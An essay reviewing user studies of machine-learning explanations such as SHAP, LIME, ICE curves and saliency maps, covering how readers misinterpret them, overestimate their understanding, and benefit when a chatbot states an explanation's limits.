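Xuan and colleagues conclude that people easily read too much into explanations that are easy to understand. The two easiest explanations have the lowest scores in the last column, but neither was significantly worse than showing the model itself. The statements also differed between explanations, so some may have been harder to judge. The evidence is stronger that people are better at reading what an explanation contains than at noticing what it lacks, since this held for all four types.

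Some participants may have answered from general knowledge. Many people know that a high body mass index is linked to diabetes, and someone who marked the statement as true could have been right about the model. That answer still counted as an error because the chart didn't support it. Jalali, Haslhofer and colleagues (2023) ran into this problem in a trial experiment for *Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods*. Participants relied on the meaning of feature names such as "crime rate" instead of the explanation, so the researchers renamed the features F1 to F5.

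### How readers fill the gaps

Interviews can show whether people draw unsupported conclusions from the explanation itself. In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people with no machine learning training about a neural network that scored applications for a higher credit card limit. They showed each participant a SHAP chart for an applicant called Alex. All nine correctly identified which features had affected his score most and whether each had raised or lowered it.

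Four participants also used the chart to work out what would happen if a feature increased, and three used it to decide what Alex should change. One reasoned that the features with negative contributions must have low values, so "we need to increase them". By the same reasoning, the lender's first refused applicant, whose debt contributed −40, would be advised to borrow more.

The participants also saw ICE (individual conditional expectation) curves, which show how the prediction for one applicant changes as a single feature varies. All nine judged a feature's importance from the shape of its curve, and they assumed Alex's curves would hold for other applicants. In the building-loan example, advice about loan length based on this assumption would be wrong for half of the applicants.

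Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues (2022) offer a reason for such mistakes in *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior*. People make sense of behaviour by forming an account of what caused it. If an explanation leaves out part of that account, they may fill it in themselves and get it wrong. On this view, a completely faithful attribution can still give its reader a false picture of the model.

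Showing participants more explanations didn't reliably correct their mistakes. When the interviewers showed the SHAP chart, the curves and a counterfactual side by side, participants had all the information they needed, but they often kept relying on the explanation they liked best. One had inferred a ranking from the curves, saw that the SHAP chart seemed to agree, and took this as proof that the curves showed importance. Another couldn't make sense of the SHAP chart and ignored it. A chatbot that answered each question with a suitable explanation didn't solve the problem either, because it never explained why the original explanation couldn't answer the question.

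### Telling readers where an explanation stops

Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi then tested a remedy on 316 people. Participants saw either SHAP charts or ICE curves for two applicants. One group got only the explanation and a short note on what it communicates. A second group could also question a chatbot, which told them when the explanation couldn't answer their question and why. For a third group, the chatbot did the same and added a complementary explanation that could answer the question.

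Everyone then answered ten questions about two new applicants, without the chatbot. Each question had a "cannot tell from this explanation" option, which was correct for six of them. For SHAP charts, these six asked what would happen if a feature increased, what the applicant could change to reach a given score, and whether a feature was the most important for all applicants.

| Help before the test | SHAP: information shown | SHAP: information missing | ICE: information missing |
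|---|---|---|---|
| Short note only | 67.6% | 28.7% | 16.4% |
| Limits stated | 79.2% | 49.7% | 34.3% |
| Limits stated and complementary explanation | 80.4% | 65.7% | 60.6% |

(The paper also reports overall accuracy for SHAP charts, as 49.3% with the note only and 76.0% with full help. The figures in the table imply about 44% and 72%.)

Participants' scores rose on questions about missing information and on questions about the information shown, so they had learned to tell the two kinds of question apart. Answering "cannot tell" to everything would have raised their scores on the first kind but lowered their scores on the second.

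Practice may account for part of the benefit of stating the limits. The chatbot groups had to ask at least five questions about each applicant and took about 16 minutes in total, compared with 10 minutes for the group without a chatbot. Practice is less likely to account for the benefit of the complementary explanation (16 percentage points for SHAP charts and 26 for ICE curves), because the two chatbot groups spent similar amounts of time on the task.

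No group in this test received complementary explanations without also being told the limits, so the evidence that such explanations aren't enough by themselves comes from the nine interviews. The test also took place right after the training, so it doesn't show whether people would remember the limits a month later.

The result for the short note may matter most to the lender, since many explanations come with a sentence about what the scores mean. People who had such a sentence still missed 71% of the gaps in a SHAP chart. The chatbot stated a limit when someone asked a question that the explanation couldn't answer, so these results don't show that a printed list of limits would work as well. A language model classified 77.5% of the participants' questions as being about something the explanation didn't show. With SHAP charts, the most common of these questions was what the applicant should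 change.

### The feeling of understanding

People tend to think they understand how something works until they have to explain it or use their knowledge. Psychologists call this the illusion of explanatory depth. In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) tested whether SHAP explanations produce this illusion. Participants played private lenders and studied a table of 16 loan requests. Each request had a predicted risk of default, and each cell's shading showed that feature's SHAP value.

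The researchers observed 40 people in moderated sessions and tested another 107 online. Participants rated their understanding of the model lower after answering questions about it. The lower ratings show that they had been overconfident, but don't identify which of their beliefs were false. The model was a random forest with seven features, so people can overestimate their understanding of even a fairly small model.

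Recent studies that report clearer explanations often measure clarity by asking people to rate it. In a preliminary experiment in *ContextualSHAP* (2025), a language model added text to SHAP charts. Laypeople rated how understandable the explanations were, and the average rose from 1.55 for the chart alone to 2.64 with generic text and 3.28 with text adapted to the context. *Mind the XAI Gap* (2025) also used a language model to explain predictions to non-experts. The model's explanations scored 1.00 for practical quality, compared with −0.16 for LIME's charts, and the confidence intervals didn't overlap.

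These benefits matter, since an applicant can't use an explanation she can't follow. But ratings don't show whether people draw the right conclusions. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, participants rated feature importance and the two-feature plot as the easiest explanations, yet most overlooked what these explanations lacked. In the chatbot experiment, complementary explanations greatly improved people's answers without significantly changing how easy they found the explanation.

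### Predicting and editing

Another way to test whether people understand a model is to have them try to change its output. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021) gave 173 participants hotel reviews that a model had classified as genuine or fake. For each review, participants guessed the model's answer and then edited the text to lower the model's confidence in that answer, without changing the opinion of the hotel. They could see the effect of every edit.

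Each person worked through 20 training reviews and 10 test reviews. During training, most groups saw the words with the highest attributions highlighted. The test had no highlights, so people had to apply what they had learned to new reviews.

| Model | Help during training | Correct guesses | Fall in confidence, training (points) | Fall in confidence, test (points) | Predictions flipped, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
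| Linear | None | 53.1% | 8.0 | 5.9 | 15.0% |
| Linear | Model's own coefficients | 54.5% | 21.3 | 8.9 | 16.0% |
| BERT | None | 57.1% | 10.7 | 9.2 | 12.4% |
| BERT | LIME | 56.4% | 10.2 | 6.1 | 7.7% |
| BERT | Integrated Gradients | 56.6% | 16.5 | 10.4 | 13.6% |
| BERT | Coefficients of a linear imitation | 60.5% | 22.6 | 14.9 | 21.3% |
| BERT | Same coefficients and a list of cue words | 55.7% | 29.9 | 23.6 | 31.6% |

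None of the explanations significantly improved people's guesses. In the editing test, the linear model's coefficients helped by about 3 points, but the evidence for this is weak (95% confidence interval −0.2 to 6.0). The text reports the effect as significant at the 5% level, while the results table marks it only at 10%. With BERT, neither LIME nor Integrated Gradients had a clear effect in the test, but with about 25 people per group, the experiment could have missed a small one.

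Integrated Gradients did help during training, when people could see the highlights for the review they were editing. The attributions therefore contained useful information about each review, but participants couldn't apply it to the next one. LIME's problem seems to be at least partly the explanation itself. People followed its highlights closely, and 67% of their first word substitutions were among the top fifth of highlighted words, but these edits lowered the model's confidence less than edits to the words that Integrated Gradients highlighted.

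The most effective help was a global explanation, a list of the 20 words most strongly associated with each class by a linear model that Arora and colleagues trained to imitate BERT. The linear model matched BERT's answer on only 88% of new reviews, so the list described BERT imperfectly. But people could also see from the list which words to add, whereas a local attribution scores only the words already in a review. Zhou and colleagues had found that simulated readers struggled to form general rules from local explanations, and this experiment suggests that real readers do better when given the general pattern directly.

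Experiments like this are expensive, so some researchers use language models in place of human readers. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that these language models can predict another model's answers from the input alone, without using the explanations. Their correct predictions therefore aren't evidence that people would learn anything from the explanations.

### Reading explanations near the boundary

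Jalali and colleagues tested whether people could apply explanations to other inputs of the same class. Their 46 participants, who all had technical backgrounds, used either LIME or SHAP. They studied explanations of three apartments that a neural network had classed as low-price, then answered questions about how the features affected two more low-price apartments. One was far from the decision boundary and the other close to it. Participants gained two points for each correct answer and lost one for each wrong answer.

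With SHAP, the average score was 8.18 for the apartment far from the boundary and 5.55 for the one near it. With LIME, the scores were 5.42 and 6.00, which did not differ significantly. SHAP users lost their advantage near the boundary. The drop in their scores could reflect a limit of the explanations, since attributions for three confidently classified apartments may not describe a borderline one. But the test had only one apartment at each distance, and everyone answered questions about the distant one first, so fatigue or other differences between the apartments could also explain the drop.

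Participants judged their own performance poorly here too. Of the 20 the researchers asked, 15 found the apartment near the boundary easier, but none of those 15 had answered the questions about it correctly.

In a later task, participants had to predict the network's output for two apartments that it misclassified. At first, 4 of the 24 LIME users and 7 of the 22 SHAP users succeeded. After studying explanations of other misclassified apartments and of counterfactual examples near the boundary, 15 LIME users and 12 SHAP users succeeded. Examples from both sides of a boundary may well help people locate it. However, practice may account for some of the improvement, because the second attempt used the same two apartments and questions, and no group repeated the task without the new explanations.

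Participants also misread the SHAP charts because each chart had its own scale. A feature with a tiny contribution could get a long bar, and participants took it to be important. These errors did not depend on how accurate the attributions were, and a lender can prevent them by using the same scale on every chart.

### Comparing attributions with a placebo

People may do better with an explanation simply because it makes them pay more attention. To control for this, Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020), in *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, gave some of their 796 participants random scores. Others saw SHAP values or the coefficients from ridge or lasso linear regression. Everyone compared two models that predicted Airbnb listing prices and chose the one they expected to be more accurate.

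| Scores shown | Correct choices, 19 features | Correct choices, 27 features | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 49.5% | 60.2% | 54.8% |
| Ridge coefficients | 55.1% | 46.7% | 50.9% |
| Lasso coefficients | 54.1% | 54.3% | 54.2% |
| SHAP | 52.6% | 69.5% | 61.6% |

Random scores contain no information, so the 60.2% may come from the prediction errors, which the screen also showed for each model on the listing. Dinu and colleagues point out that always choosing the model with the smaller error would be right in five of the ten comparisons with 19 features and six of the ten with 27, which closely matches the results for random scores. SHAP's advantage over random scores was about 3 points with 19 features and 9 points with 27.

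With 27 features, people who saw ridge coefficients did 13.5 points worse than those who saw random scores, even though the coefficients came directly from the models and so described them exactly. The coefficients may have distracted people from the displayed error, which was a simple clue. The explanation types aren't perfectly comparable, though, because the ridge and lasso groups judged linear models while the SHAP group judged more complex ones.

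The experiment had no group without an explanation, and an attribution that beats a placebo may still be no better than showing only the prediction. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes a test in which 242 people tried to predict an image classifier's decisions. Some had trained with placebo maps, which highlighted whatever stood out in a picture, regardless of what the classifier used. They predicted less accurately than people who had trained without any explanation.

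### When the map points to the answer

*Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development* (Im, Andreas and Zhou, 2023) tried to rule out bad explanations as a cause of failure. It tested Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad and artificial heat maps that followed simple rules and nearly gave away the correct answer. Some participants, all of whom had experience with machine learning, chose the better of two models that detected buses and trains. Others predicted whether blurring part of a picture would change a model's answer.

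People without maps chose the better model 67.8% of the time, compared with 75.6% for people who had the artificial maps throughout. In the blurring task, the figures were 56.9% and 68.1%. Neither difference was statistically significant, but the width of the confidence intervals implies only about six people per group, so the study could easily have missed a real benefit of this size. Still, if people get a quarter to a third of the answers wrong with maps that nearly reveal the answers, more accurate attributions alone won't eliminate reader errors.

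The maps changed what people noticed. In the comparison of two models, one model was detecting cars and other road vehicles. This appeared in 42% of the descriptions by people with artificial maps, compared with 17% of those by people without maps. In the blurring task, the useful pattern was that when the model had found no bus or train in a picture, it still found none after the picture was blurred. Of the people without maps, 83% described this pattern, compared with 12.5% of those with Grad-CAM or SmoothGrad. People with maps may have written about the maps instead of everything they had noticed, but some Grad-CAM users proposed more complicated rules, involving the angle of the vehicle or streaks of similar colour.
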